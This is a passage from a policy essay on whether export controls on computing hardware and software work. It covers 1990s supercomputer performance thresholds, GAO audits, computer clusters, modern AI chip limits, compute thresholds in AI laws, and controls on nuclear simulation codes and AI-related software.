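Defenders of controls could point out that the laboratory wanted these machines. Mikhailov boasted that they were ten times faster than anything previously available in Russia and said they were for nuclear weapons work. Russian officials had argued that they needed such computers to keep their existing weapons safe and reliable without testing. The US government had also stopped the sales it reviewed, while the sales that went through were those that sellers had judged for themselves. Gary Milhollin, an advocate of stricter controls, called this a "dishonor system" and told Congress that the sales would probably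 have stayed secret if Mikhailov had not bragged about them. That last remark also weakens the case for controls, because it means that governments were not keeping track of the hardware very well.

Congress responded with the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, passed in November 1997. In his opening statement in the U.S. Senate's *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), Senator Thad Cochran said the aim was to give the government a greater role in determining who would use exported computers, and how. Besides the notification rule for computers above 2,000 MTOPS, the act required officials to check every such computer after delivery to a tier 3 country, and it ordered GAO to review the security risks and the foreign supply of computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS. The threshold therefore came to trigger scrutiny of the customer instead of a ban on the sale.

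### The two audits of September 1998

In one of two reports published on 16 September 1998, GAO examined whether tier 3 countries could get comparable computers from outside the United States. If they could, American controls would only cost American firms money.

GAO found very little foreign competition. American companies' subsidiaries dominated the overseas market, and none of them could name a sale in a tier 3 country that it had lost to a foreign rival. Three Japanese firms competed worldwide. Two said they had sold nothing to tier 3 countries, and the third did not supply usable figures. A British firm had never sold such a system outside the European Union. A German firm had sold a few computers above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries, but Germany, like Japan and Britain, had export controls of its own. The tier 3 countries' own machines were not much of a substitute:

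- China had built at least two series of computers on American technology, with an initial performance of about 2,500 MTOPS. It announced a newer model at 13,000, which US officials had not confirmed.
- India's Param computers ran on American microprocessors. US officials put them at about 2,000 MTOPS but had not been allowed to test them.
- Russia, according to one Energy Department official, had never built a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS. Observers thought it was 3 to 10 years behind the West.

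GAO concluded that tier 3 countries could not get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restriction.

The Commerce Department replied that this was the wrong test. US law defined foreign availability as supply from outside the United States, which Commerce considered a Cold War idea that made little sense in a global market. It argued that American computers were spreading worldwide, so a buyer did not need a Japanese manufacturer if a dealer in a third country would resell an American machine. GAO's own report partly supports this, because officials in other countries told its auditors that they did not enforce US re-export rules on American computers that had left without a licence. GAO answered that Commerce itself had told Congress that March that the key to effective controls was setting them above foreign availability. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency said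 that the United States was helping to create the foreign supply by exporting computers and parts.

The other report examined the evidence for relaxing the controls in 1996, most of which came from the 1995 Stanford study. GAO objected that the study had not shown fast computers to be uncontrollable, citing specific gaps. The study said that the cost of stopping leaks to countries of concern had become intolerable, but did not estimate it. It listed six factors that make computers hard to control, but gave only vague cut-offs. For instance, it put the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult at anywhere from 200 to several thousand. The study's principal author told GAO that the government did not collect enough data on foreign military computing for anyone to assess it.

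The government had not filled these gaps. A former Defense Department official said the department had made no threat assessment because nobody had asked for one. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had gathered information on how other countries could use fast computers in nuclear weapons work, but the officials revising the controls did not use it. The Energy Department completed a formal study only in June 1998, two and a half years after the new rules. By then, computer export licences had fallen from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

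These audits are the best evidence that the United States still had something to control in 1998, but they do not show that controls at 2,000 MTOPS were working. GAO's Harold Johnson told the Senate that his team had assessed how the government reached its decision and had not tried to work out the right threshold. The agencies gave GAO no evidence that any country of concern had secretly upgraded an American computer beyond the limit, which could mean that such upgrades were rare or that nobody had detected them.

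### The Cox committee on China

A U.S. House select committee chaired by Christopher Cox made the most forceful case for tighter limits in a report released in May 1999. The report mainly covered China's acquisition of American military technology, including the theft of nuclear weapon designs, and had a chapter on computers.

The committee counted as many as 603 American high-performance computers that had gone to China since 1996 or were due to go there by the autumn of 1998. Only 23 had needed licences. China had almost no high-performance computer industry of its own, and even the machines it assembled used American chips, so American sales mattered more there than they would have in a country with alternatives. China had also agreed to stop nuclear testing, which made simulation more valuable to it. Fast computers were not necessary for designing warheads, but the committee judged that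 China was using them for nuclear weapons work and that they might help it use the stolen designs without further tests.

Some of the committee's own figures weaken this. It thought that the complete three-dimensional simulations needed to assess a new warhead without testing would require at least a million MTOPS. The most powerful American machines in China were rated at about 10,000, a hundredth of that. About 77 percent of the exported machines were below 4,000 MTOPS, the level at which the Stanford researchers thought computers were already uncontrollable in 1995. The committee conceded that it was unclear how useful machines between 2,000 and 10,000 MTOPS were for the simpler simulations, and that there was little information about what China was doing with them.

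In *The Cox Committee Report: An Assessment*, Alastair Iain Johnston, Panofsky, Di Capua and colleagues (1999) criticised the whole Cox report, finding its language inflammatory, some of its important facts wrong and a number of its conclusions unwarranted. Most of their criticism concerned espionage, missiles and Chinese politics rather than computers. The Stanford centre that published their assessment had also produced the 1995 study, which the committee had found inadequate, so neither side was a disinterested judge of the other.

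### Limits on AI chips

The United States returned to performance limits in October 2022, this time for the chips that train and run large AI models. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) give reasons why hardware might again be the right thing to control. Large AI data centres are hard to hide. A government can deny someone chips, which it cannot easily do with an algorithm once it is public. Chips can be counted and their performance measured. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machinery for producing them. This is close to Johnston's account of why the early supercomputer controls worked, except that a single chip is small enough to smuggle in a suitcase.

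The October 2022 rule required a licence to export a chip to China if it exceeded limits on both arithmetic performance and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker, responded with versions for China that had slower links and nearly the same arithmetic performance. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link-speed test. Since then the main rating, total processing performance, has been a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is processing. A chip that does 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers scores 600 × 8 = 4,800, the main threshold. A second test, based on performance relative to the chip's area, covers some smaller chips.

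US policy on sales to China then loosened. After imposing a licence requirement in April 2025 on Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to fit under the 2023 limits, the government agreed that summer to allow sales again. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much faster H200, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government, and a Commerce Department rule put this into effect in January 2026. Chips rated above 4,800 still needed a licence, but officials would consider applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips rated below 21,000 with less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. This covered the H200, which rates about 15,800, but not Nvidia's B200, from the following generation, which rates about 36,000. The rule also required independent testing of the chips in the United States and capped the quantity of each product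 sent to China at half of what the maker had sold to American customers.

Whether a limit set one generation behind the best chips is still a control in the defenders' sense depends on its purpose. Such a limit can preserve some of an American lead, but a buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them, so the cap on quantity may matter more than the cap on performance.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want chip controls mainly to keep advanced AI away from terrorists and rogue states. They compare AI chips to the fissile material in nuclear weapons and argue that governments should know where the high-end ones are and prevent smuggling. They would require exporters to obtain licences and record each sale, and would build features into the chips that help confirm their location. Such a system only has to keep large stocks of chips from groups that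 could not make their own, which is easier than outpacing a large country with its own chip industry and closer to what the supercomputer controls managed in the early 1980s.

### Legal duties that depend on training compute

Other laws use training compute to decide which AI developers have to take precautions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, so it measures a quantity of work rather than the speed of a machine.

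The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce them.

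In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, kept the 10^26 threshold. It requires developers of models above that threshold to publish safety information and report critical incidents, and places further duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses 10^26.

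To see what the European figure means in hardware, suppose a chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and manages 40 percent of it during training. The time needed is

10^25 / (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds,

or about 289,000 chip-days. A company with 10,000 such chips would reach the threshold in 29 days, and one with 100 chips would need nearly eight years. A count of operations can therefore pick out the few developers with very large data centres and leave everybody else alone, which is the main attraction of these thresholds.

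The European computing threshold applies only to general-purpose models, and California's law covers only models trained on broad data for a wide range of tasks. A program that designs only antennas or only molecules therefore falls outside both, however much computing it uses. Sastry and colleagues favour controls on computing, but one limit they list for this approach is that some specialised models need little computing and could still be dangerous.

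## The case that performance limits fail

Critics argue that performance limits become obsolete because, within a few years, ordinary shops sell computers that exceed them. Buyers who don't want to wait can connect several permitted computers to match the performance of a forbidden one. Countries that can't import fast computers also have a reason to pay their own engineers to build them, so the exporting country may eventually lose its customers as well as its control over who has the technology.

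James Lewis argues in *H200* that performance limits fail, drawing on his experience as the official contact for questions about the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), which raised the thresholds. He republished the essay when Washington was debating whether to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. In his account, buyers got around the MTOPS thresholds by combining slower chips, officials had to keep revising the numbers, and the controls encouraged China to build its own chip industry. He sees the same pattern in satellites and drones. After the United States blocked satellite exports to China, European firms developed their own components and advertised them as free of American controls. After it refused to sell drones to Turkey, Turkey became a major drone exporter. Lewis concedes that controls can make a rival's programmes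 more expensive and its products worse, but he thinks this effect is too small to make up for the damage to American industry. His short essay does not estimate how far China or Turkey would have got if the United States had sold to them freely.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* makes a more detailed case from CoCom's history. Lind and Mastanduno argue that control lists tend to grow, which makes them harder to enforce and gives allies more reason to cheat. In the 1970s, for example, American officials shifted their attention from products to the know-how behind them. An influential 1976 report argued for controlling even commercial computers, because their wide use would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. The Soviet Union still obtained key technologies through smuggling, espionage and purchases in third countries. Lind and Mastanduno think it fell behind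 mainly because its economy could not make good use of what it got, a weakness that China does not share.

There is also evidence that export controls helped. Maurice Mountain, who ran the US Defense Department's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. His figure covers the whole lead, so it doesn't show how much of it was due to controls, and he was judging his own programme. Soon afterwards, the CIA revealed that weak enforcement had helped the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits.

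### Joining small computers into large ones

A cluster is a group of ordinary computers that work on the same problem over a network. Its owner buys the computers, plugs them into a network switch and installs software, much of it free, that lets a program on one machine divide the problem into pieces, send one to each machine and assemble the results. If each computer is below the control threshold, the owner can build the whole cluster without a licence.

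Splitting a job among many computers speeds it up more when the pieces rarely need results from one another. If a job that takes one computer 100 hours consists of thousands of separate calculations, such as rendering the frames of an animated film, 100 computers can finish it in about an hour.

Now suppose that the job is a simulation with 360,000 steps, each taking one second on a single computer. After every step, the computers have to exchange results from the edges of their pieces, which takes a tenth of a second over an office network. With n computers the job takes

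360,000 × (1/n + 0.1) seconds.

That comes to 15 hours with 20 computers and 11 hours with 100. Adding more computers can't bring it below 10 hours, because the exchanges alone take that long. If the links were fifty times faster, 100 processors would finish in 1.2 hours.

Goodman and colleagues described this limitation in their 1995 study. The networks in most clusters were 10 to 100 times worse than the links inside purpose-built parallel computers, in both bandwidth and latency. A cluster of about 16 workstations could still match such computers on many applications. Clusters did well at image analysis and some fluid-flow problems, but badly at weather prediction and certain large systems of equations. Although Goodman and colleagues had little doubt that most clusters were uncontrollable, they decided not to use them in setting the floor for the threshold.

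Five years later, GAO called the control system "ineffective", mainly because of clusters. Its audit of December 2000 reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, while the threshold for tier 3 countries was 28,000. Connecting the computers added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost. One of the clusters pictured in the audit was at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. A classified study had already warned the government in 1994 that advances in computing would seriously weaken the controls by the turn of the century.

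The figure of 70,000 overstates what a buyer got. GAO cautioned against multiplying one machine's rating by the number of machines, because this ignores the time spent distributing tasks and exchanging results. The Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory estimated that clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said clusters were harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. Livermore thought this would matter much less in India and China, where skilled labour was plentiful and cheap.

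The State Department defended the 2002 increase by pointing to clusters. GAO replied by citing an October 2001 Defense Department analysis, which found that a cluster could not match a single high-performance computer. Both departments could be right, since a cluster might match a single computer on some programs but not on others.

Restricting the network equipment held little promise, because firms around the world already made it and it was fairly cheap. In 2000 the Defense Department was considering a more plausible idea, which was to focus controls on computers with specialised processors and very fast access to memory. Industry experts estimated the whole market for these at about 300 machines a year, few enough to track.

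Clustering computers undermines a limit on searching through designs more than a limit on running the largest simulations. A design optimizer that tests 10,000 antenna shapes can simulate each one on a different computer, which needs to send back only a score. A cluster suits this work well, provided that each simulation fits on one machine. A weapons code that simulates a single large design in three dimensions is much harder to divide among computers.

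### Supercomputers built in India and China

India's supercomputer programme is the critics' best example of a control that created a competitor. The country's weather bureau installed an American Cray X-MP in 1986, but the conditions of the sale kept other scientists from using it. According to Goodman and colleagues, the high price of foreign machines and the restrictions on them led Indian engineers to build their own. The Param 8600 appeared in 1992, with 64 processors and a peak speed of 1.5 billion floating-point operations per second. By 1995 India had installed more than 30 Param systems, including some in Canada, France, Germany, Russia and the United Kingdom.

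China started earlier, in 1978, when its National Defense Science and Technology University began work on a counterpart to the Cray-1. The Galaxy-I passed its official tests in 1983 at 100 million instructions per second. The Galaxy-II followed in 1992 at 400 million floating-point operations per second, 2.5 times the theoretical peak of the 1970s Cray-1. The speeds given for the Param and the Galaxy-II are ratings, not measurements on a demanding program, so they probably overstate the machines' performance in practice.

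These projects still relied heavily on Western chips. Their builders got technical information from the chip makers later than American firms did and had to write much of their own software. Goodman and colleagues found that by 1995, ordinary American workstations with several processors had overtaken most, if not all, of the machines built outside the West. The American mass market therefore did more than foreign supercomputer builders to make the thresholds obsolete in the 1990s.

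In 2015 the United States refused to let Intel supply chips to several Chinese supercomputing centres, including the one that ran Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer. In June 2016 China unveiled the Sunway TaihuLight, which used processors designed in China. Its measured speed on Linpack, the standard benchmark for ranking supercomputers, was 93 quadrillion floating-point operations per second, nearly three times Tianhe-2's result. The refusal cannot have started the project, because designing a processor takes years, but it did not stop China from having the fastest machine. Earlier restrictions may have encouraged China to invest in its own processors, although it had other reasons to want them.

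### The Power Mac and the PlayStation

On 31 August 1999, Apple introduced the Power Mac G4 as the first personal computer with "supercomputer-level performance", meaning more than a billion floating-point operations per second (Apple, 1999). The export rules measured performance in MTOPS, so Apple's definition was not the legal one. Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”* describes how Apple then used the rules for publicity. Steve Jobs, who ran Apple, said the company was barred from exporting the computer to more than 50 countries. A television advertisement showed the G4 surrounded by tanks and called PCs with Intel's Pentium chips harmless.

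TechJunkie's *Was Apple’s 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?* puts the 450-megahertz G4 at 2,775 MTOPS. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's rule of 3 August, a company could sell that computer to an ordinary civilian buyer in a tier 3 country without a licence, but had to give the advance notice required by the 1997 law. A sale to a military buyer needed a licence. On 23 January 2000 the thresholds for notification and for military buyers both rose to 6,500 MTOPS, so these requirements applied to the G4 for less than five months.

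Jobs's figure of more than 50 countries roughly matches tiers 3 and 4 combined, but only the few countries in tier 4 faced anything close to a ban. The G4 was legally a dual-use product, not a weapon. The joke about Pentiums had some basis, since the Arms Control Association puts Pentium III desktop computers at about 1,300 MTOPS, below the notification level. Intel expected to release chips of more than 5,000 MTOPS the following year.

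Japan's controls on Sony's PlayStation 2 caused a similar stir in April 2000. Japanese law required a permit to export more than $472 worth of goods with possible military uses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sony’s High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*. The console cost $376, so anyone taking two out of the country without a permit risked up to five years in prison. Japanese newspapers reported that its fast image processing resembled what a missile guidance system needs.

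Accounts differ on how the controls began. Hong, an editor at a website for game developers, wrote that the trade ministry first acted in March because of the console's encryption and added the military grounds in April. According to Widescreen Review, a ministry official dated the controls to March, and the ministry had classed the console among "general-purpose products related to conventional weapons". Sony said the controls meant little more than extra paperwork. The ministry soon simplified the procedure, and Widescreen Review quoted the trade minister, Takashi Fukaya, explaining that the console was "after all, a general-purpose product". Sony had shipped 1.4 million consoles in Japan in the first month.

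The ministry's worry had some basis. In 2010 the US Air Force built a supercomputer from about 1,700 consoles of the next model, the PlayStation 3, and used it for work such as processing radar images. But requiring permits for consoles would have been a poor way to stop another military from doing the same, because millions were on sale around the world.

### Raising the limit every year

Defenders of performance limits reply that a government can raise the limit each year to keep it above mass-market performance, and so continue to impose some delay.

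American officials showed that they could review the limits regularly, but they were slow to start. Goodman and colleagues complained in 1995 that the government put off reviews until industry had built up "a great deal of contentious pressure". The July 1999 revision was also late. Observers had expected it since the start of the year, but the Clinton administration postponed it to avoid partisan attacks over China, according to the Arms Control Association. With that revision, the administration promised to review its policy every six months. It repeated the promise in the Federal Register (2000) and largely kept it until January 2001, but the next increase took another year.

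The reviews mostly followed the market. Officials chose 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000 because they expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 to be widely available within months. GAO counted 172 military applications that had run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the president's report to Congress addressed only 22 of them. In 2002, Defense Department officials told GAO that the administration had based the new threshold of 190,000 on the market and on what it thought it could control, not on the computers' military uses. Computers at or below that level could meet 98 percent of the department's own military computing needs. Raising a limit in this way keeps it enforceable, but the limit obstructs fewer tasks each time.

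Frequent increases were also hard to coordinate with other countries. The United States raised its threshold to 190,000 MTOPS without waiting for the other Wassenaar members, whose thresholds stayed at 28,000. State Department officials worried that this would make it harder to agree on other controls.

An out-of-date limit could be expensive for exporters. In July 1999 the Bureau of Export Administration estimated that leaving the thresholds unchanged could cost American firms nearly $4 billion in sales over four years. The officials who made this forecast were announcing higher thresholds, so it may be too high. A limit that kept up with the market was much less of a burden. GAO found that in 2001 the Commerce Department received only 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more. It approved 15 of them, including six for sales to China.

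The government refused only one application in a year, so the control blocked almost no sales. The refusal rate understates the control's effect, because some buyers would never have applied and the government could attach conditions to the sales it approved. Still, this record supports only a modest version of the defenders' reply. Raising a limit every year can make it easy to administer, but largely by no longer controlling the machines that most buyers want.

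### How quickly cheap design tools would spread

AI developers benefit from better algorithms as well as faster chips, so a limit on the computing used to train a model may go out of date faster than the old thresholds did. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, provided a simple illustration in early 2026. He estimated that training GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, had originally cost about $43,000, and he trained a model of similar ability for about $73. That is a fall by a factor of 589 in seven years:

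589^(1/7) ≈ 2.5 per year.

At that rate the cost halves about every nine months, whereas the MTOPS threshold took about 13 months to double. A design tool that costs $10 million to train today would cost about $640,000 in three years and $100,000 in five. GPT-2 is a small, old model that many people have practised reproducing, so design tools may not become cheaper as quickly. Some also depend on laboratory measurements, which faster chips do not make cheaper to collect.

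Developers can also find ways around weaker hardware. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 language model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of the chips that Nvidia had made for China with slower links. Its engineers arranged the work so that the chips kept computing while data was in transit. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters in use (37 billion) by the number of words and word fragments in the training data (14.8 trillion) and then by 6:

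6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

This is about a third of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk.

Most users don't need to train a model if somebody else releases a good one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in October 2025 that models anyone could download lagged the best models by an average of about three months. The estimate covered general-purpose models, and the delay for narrow tools can be longer or shorter, depending on who wants to copy them.

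The protein-structure program AlphaFold 3 is a closer comparison. When Google DeepMind announced it in May 2024, outsiders could use it only through a website with restrictions. About six months later, in November, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, which had similar accuracy and which anyone could download and use for any purpose. Both programs predict structures, so they correspond to the simulator in a design loop. In October 2025, about 17 months after the AlphaFold 3 announcement, the MIT group also released BoltzGen, a free tool that designs new proteins to bind to a target the user chooses. Academic researchers wanted these programs for medicine and biology and had strong reasons to publish them, so a limit on chip exports to hostile countries would not have delayed the releases much.

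Whether a control is worthwhile depends on how many months of delay it adds. To measure this for a design tool, researchers could choose a demanding but harmless design problem and a standard for solving it. They would record the gap between when the best restricted tool first met that standard and when somebody first met it with openly released programs and uncontrolled hardware. Copying takes time even without a control, so they would have to subtract the equivalent gap for similar unrestricted tools.

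If the old thresholds really would have cost $4 billion in sales over four years and delayed a weapons programme by a year, each month of delay would have cost about $330 million. A delay of only one month would have cost the full $4 billion. Either price could be reasonable if the exporting country used the time to develop a defence, but not if it left the time unused.

Nobody could have made such a calculation in the 1990s. For their 1998 study, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer asked US security agencies which countries could make productive use of fast computers. GAO quoted their statement that they "received few answers".

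## The case for controlling the programs

A country that buys a fast computer still has to write or obtain the program to run on it, and people who favour controlling programs think this is harder than buying the computer. The developers of the American weapons codes spent decades correcting them against real nuclear tests. The finished codes therefore contain much of what the developers learned from the tests, and anyone who gets a copy has that knowledge without testing any weapons.

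In *Investigation and Prosecution of Dr. Wen Ho Lee*, Reno and Freeh (2000) described one laboratory's codes, data and input files as the product of about 50 years of weapons development and hundreds of billions of dollars. Reno, the US attorney general, and Freeh, the FBI director, were defending their prosecution of a Los Alamos scientist who had copied such files, so they had a reason to make the files sound valuable. Their estimate also covers much more than the programs.

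The record of the weapons laboratory at Livermore is a less partisan measure of how long weapons codes take to develop. In 1995 the US weapons programme aimed to run a basic three-dimensional simulation of a complete system on a 100-teraflop computer within ten years, and Livermore did so in 2005. Designers took much longer to be able to use detailed three-dimensional codes routinely. McCoy, Clouse and Neely, in *Reflections on Notable Events in High Performance Computing at LLNL Since 1995*, dated the first demonstration of that ability to about 2019 and expected it to become standard practice in 2025. Livermore's computers also became far faster over that period, so writing the software accounts for only part of the delay.

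The other main argument is that a law can define a program by what it does, and such a definition does not go out of date when chips improve. A computer rated at 195 MTOPS was a supercomputer in 1991 and an ordinary desktop by the end of the decade, but a program that predicts the effects of a nuclear explosion does the same thing on any computer. The definition can also cover new forms of the program, such as an AI model trained to imitate a weapons code, which would share none of the original's source code but make the same kind of predictions.

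Program controls also restrict fewer people than computer controls do. Weather forecasters, carmakers and banks all want fast computers, but they have no use for a nuclear weapons code. This advantage shrinks as programs become more general. For example, a tool that designs drug molecules has far more civilian users than military ones.

### Secrecy, export lists and conditional distribution

The United States controls nuclear software at three levels. The strictest, secrecy by law, applies to weapons codes. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 created the present definition of Restricted Data, which Reno and Freeh summarise as information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons that the Department of Energy has not authorised for release. The full definition also covers the production of nuclear materials and their use in generating energy. It applies to information in any form, so it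 can cover programs as well as drawings.

Lawyers call such information "born secret", because it belongs to the category as soon as it exists, without an official having to classify it. On a literal reading, the category would include a weapon design that a private company's AI model produced. The courts have never settled how far the government can enforce the rule against people who had no access to official secrets.

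Export lists are the next level, and they name some software by its function. The Wassenaar Arrangement's munitions list covers software specially designed for military use and for modelling, simulating or evaluating weapon systems. A separate entry covers software for determining the effects of conventional, nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Only the first entry depends on the software's intended purpose, so the second can cover a program written for civil defence. The US Munitions List also covers tools that simulate the conditions a nuclear detonation creates, or their effects on equipment, structures and people.

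The loosest level is conditional distribution, where the government lets many people have a program but checks who they are. The best-known example is MCNP, a Los Alamos program that simulates how radiation passes through matter. The user describes the shapes, materials and radiation source, and the program calculates quantities such as the dose behind a shield. It follows particles one at a time, using random numbers to decide how far each one travels and what happens when it hits an atom.

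Suppose a hospital wants to know how much radiation from a treatment machine gets through a wall. The program follows a million particles and 10,000 of them reach the other side, so the estimate is 1 percent. The standard error of that estimate is

√(p × (1 − p) / N) = √(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000,000) ≈ 0.0001,

or 0.01 percentage points. To halve the error, the program would have to follow four times as many particles.

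The Monte Carlo method that MCNP uses has been public since Nicholas Metropolis and Stanislaw Ulam described it in 1949. MCNP adds a detailed treatment of the physics and a long record of checks against experiments. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *How To Get The MCNP Code* lists numerous test problems and libraries of nuclear data in the package.

MCNP is unclassified, but the Department of Energy controls it under Part 810, which governs exports of unclassified nuclear technology and assistance, according to the department's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities*. Only the Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory distributes the program. RSICC says the department regards software as an "enabling technology" that can aid proliferation. Sending MCNP to a country that is not on an approved list, or to a citizen of such a country,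 requires a specific authorisation.

US citizens can ask for the source code, while Los Alamos advises everyone else to ask for the executable, which runs but is hard to read or alter. A university student needs a detailed statement from the course instructor about what the program is for, and approval typically takes two weeks. Users also sign RSICC's *Software Export Control Agreement*. The 2016 version requires them to promise that their work has no direct or indirect connection with weapons of mass destruction, and bars distribution to companies and citizens of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria.

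MCNP is widely distributed despite these conditions. *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)* (2024) reports that the centre had distributed more than 23,000 copies since 2010, over 27 percent of them (at least 6,200) to foreign organisations. A later RSICC count put the total above 26,000.

People who can't get MCNP have free alternatives. Researchers at MIT began writing OpenMC in 2011 and published its source code. Geant4, from an international collaboration based at the European physics laboratory CERN, is also free. Both programs follow particles through matter by the same general method as MCNP. MCNP handles more kinds of particle than OpenMC and has a longer record of validation, which matters to a reactor company that has to satisfy a regulator. But OpenMC can do many of the same calculations.

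OpenMC is exempt from the controls because Part 810 does not apply to publicly available technology. The Commerce Department has a similar exemption for published software, but Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Export Control Overview* (2020) notes that it holds only if the public can pass the software on without restriction. The legal difference between MCNP and OpenMC is therefore that OpenMC is published, although supporters of program controls usually stress what a program does. Someone who is refused a copy of MCNP probably loses some convenience and some confidence in their results. The US government does at least get a list of MCNP's users and their stated purposes, which nobody has for OpenMC.

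### Three rules on AI-related software

The United States has written three export rules that come close to controlling AI design tools. One covered software for analysing satellite images, another covers software for machines that make DNA, and the third covered the trained parameters of large AI models. Only the DNA rule still has any practical effect.

The image rule took effect on 6 January 2020. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a licence to export the software anywhere except Canada. To come under the rule, a program had to be specially designed for training a deep convolutional neural network, then the standard kind of AI model for images, to analyse geospatial images or three-dimensional point data automatically. It also had to do four things:

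- provide a graphical interface in which the user picks out examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house;
- adjust those examples for scale, colour and rotation;
- train the network to detect the object;
- use the trained network to find the object in other images by matching its rotational pattern.

These conditions cover how the software is built, including its graphical interface and type of network, as well as its function of finding objects in satellite images. A program that ran from typed commands would not have met the first condition, even if it found vehicles equally well. The reference to convolutional networks also soon became outdated, because in October 2020 Google researchers published the vision transformer, a model that recognises images without convolution.

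*Export Control on Artificial Intelligence Software May Have Unintended Consequences*, from SPIE, a professional society for optics, objected that the rule was also too broad. The rule left terms such as "geospatial imagery" and "rotational pattern" undefined, so it might apply to software that self-driving cars use to map roads. SPIE added that countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement might already have better software than the rule described. A rule that describes a particular product in vague terms can evidently be both too narrow and too broad.

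The Bureau of Industry and Security had put the software in a temporary category that lasts one year and can be extended twice, by a year each time, while the United States seeks agreement from other countries. Its *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) records that Wassenaar did not formally convene in 2020 because of the pandemic and did not discuss the proposal enough in 2021. The second extension ran to 6 January 2023. A third extension would have needed a special determination and a published notice.

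The control has almost certainly lapsed, although the entry is still in the regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* gives January 2023 as the date when the software leaves the special category, unless the Bureau has reclassified it or renewed the control, and cites no amendment after January 2022. CustomsMobile's copy of the supplement, checked in June 2026, gives the same date. The table still lists an epoxy whose control was due to end in 2016, so a listing doesn't show that a control is in force.

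The rule on genetic software has lasted longer. In October 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to require licences for software designed for certain machines that make DNA or RNA, if it can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. Base's *ECCN 2D352*, an online copy of the list entry, has the same wording.

This rule applies to software based on what it does, but only if the software is tied to a particular kind of machine. Its wording does not cover a separate AI model that proposes sequences and was not designed for such a machine. The rule therefore covers a link between design and production, but not most of the design work.

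One commenter objected that the words "capable of" might cover software designed for other purposes, and that exporters might not know what their product could do. The Bureau replied that limiting the rule to software designed to generate pathogens and toxins would have made it "far too narrow". The commenter was right that capability is harder to judge than purpose, but sellers could easily evade a test of purpose by describing the product differently. Tying the rule to listed machines limits how much software the broad test covers. The Bureau expected only about 15 additional licence applications.

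The rule also had international support from the start. It implemented a decision by the Australia Group, a forum of 42 countries and the European Union that coordinates export controls related to chemical and biological weapons. Exports to most of those countries need no licence.

The third rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, covered model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. The rule's abstract in the Federal Register describes a new control on the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" dual-use models, meaning those whose developers have not published the weights. The control applied to such models if they were trained with at least 10^26 operations.

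This control was never enforced. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days before that the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The announcement did not repeal the rule, which GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found was still legally in effect a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded it on 19 November 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, confirms that the list entry for model weights has been removed.

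The model-weight rule therefore provides no evidence about whether countries can keep AI models from spreading. It would have done little to control narrow design tools anyway, because few of them need anything like 10^26 operations to train. Its size threshold would also have gone out of date, as the old supercomputer speed limits did.

### Limits built into the tool

A developer can also restrict the data used to train a tool. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that AI systems have no distinctive software or hardware that a government could restrict without hindering ordinary computing. They think training data sets AI systems apart from other software, so export controls should focus on it. Their main concern is personal data in military targeting, but the argument also applies to design tools, because a model does best on material that resembles its training data.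 If the developer leaves out a hazardous category, the model should do badly on it.

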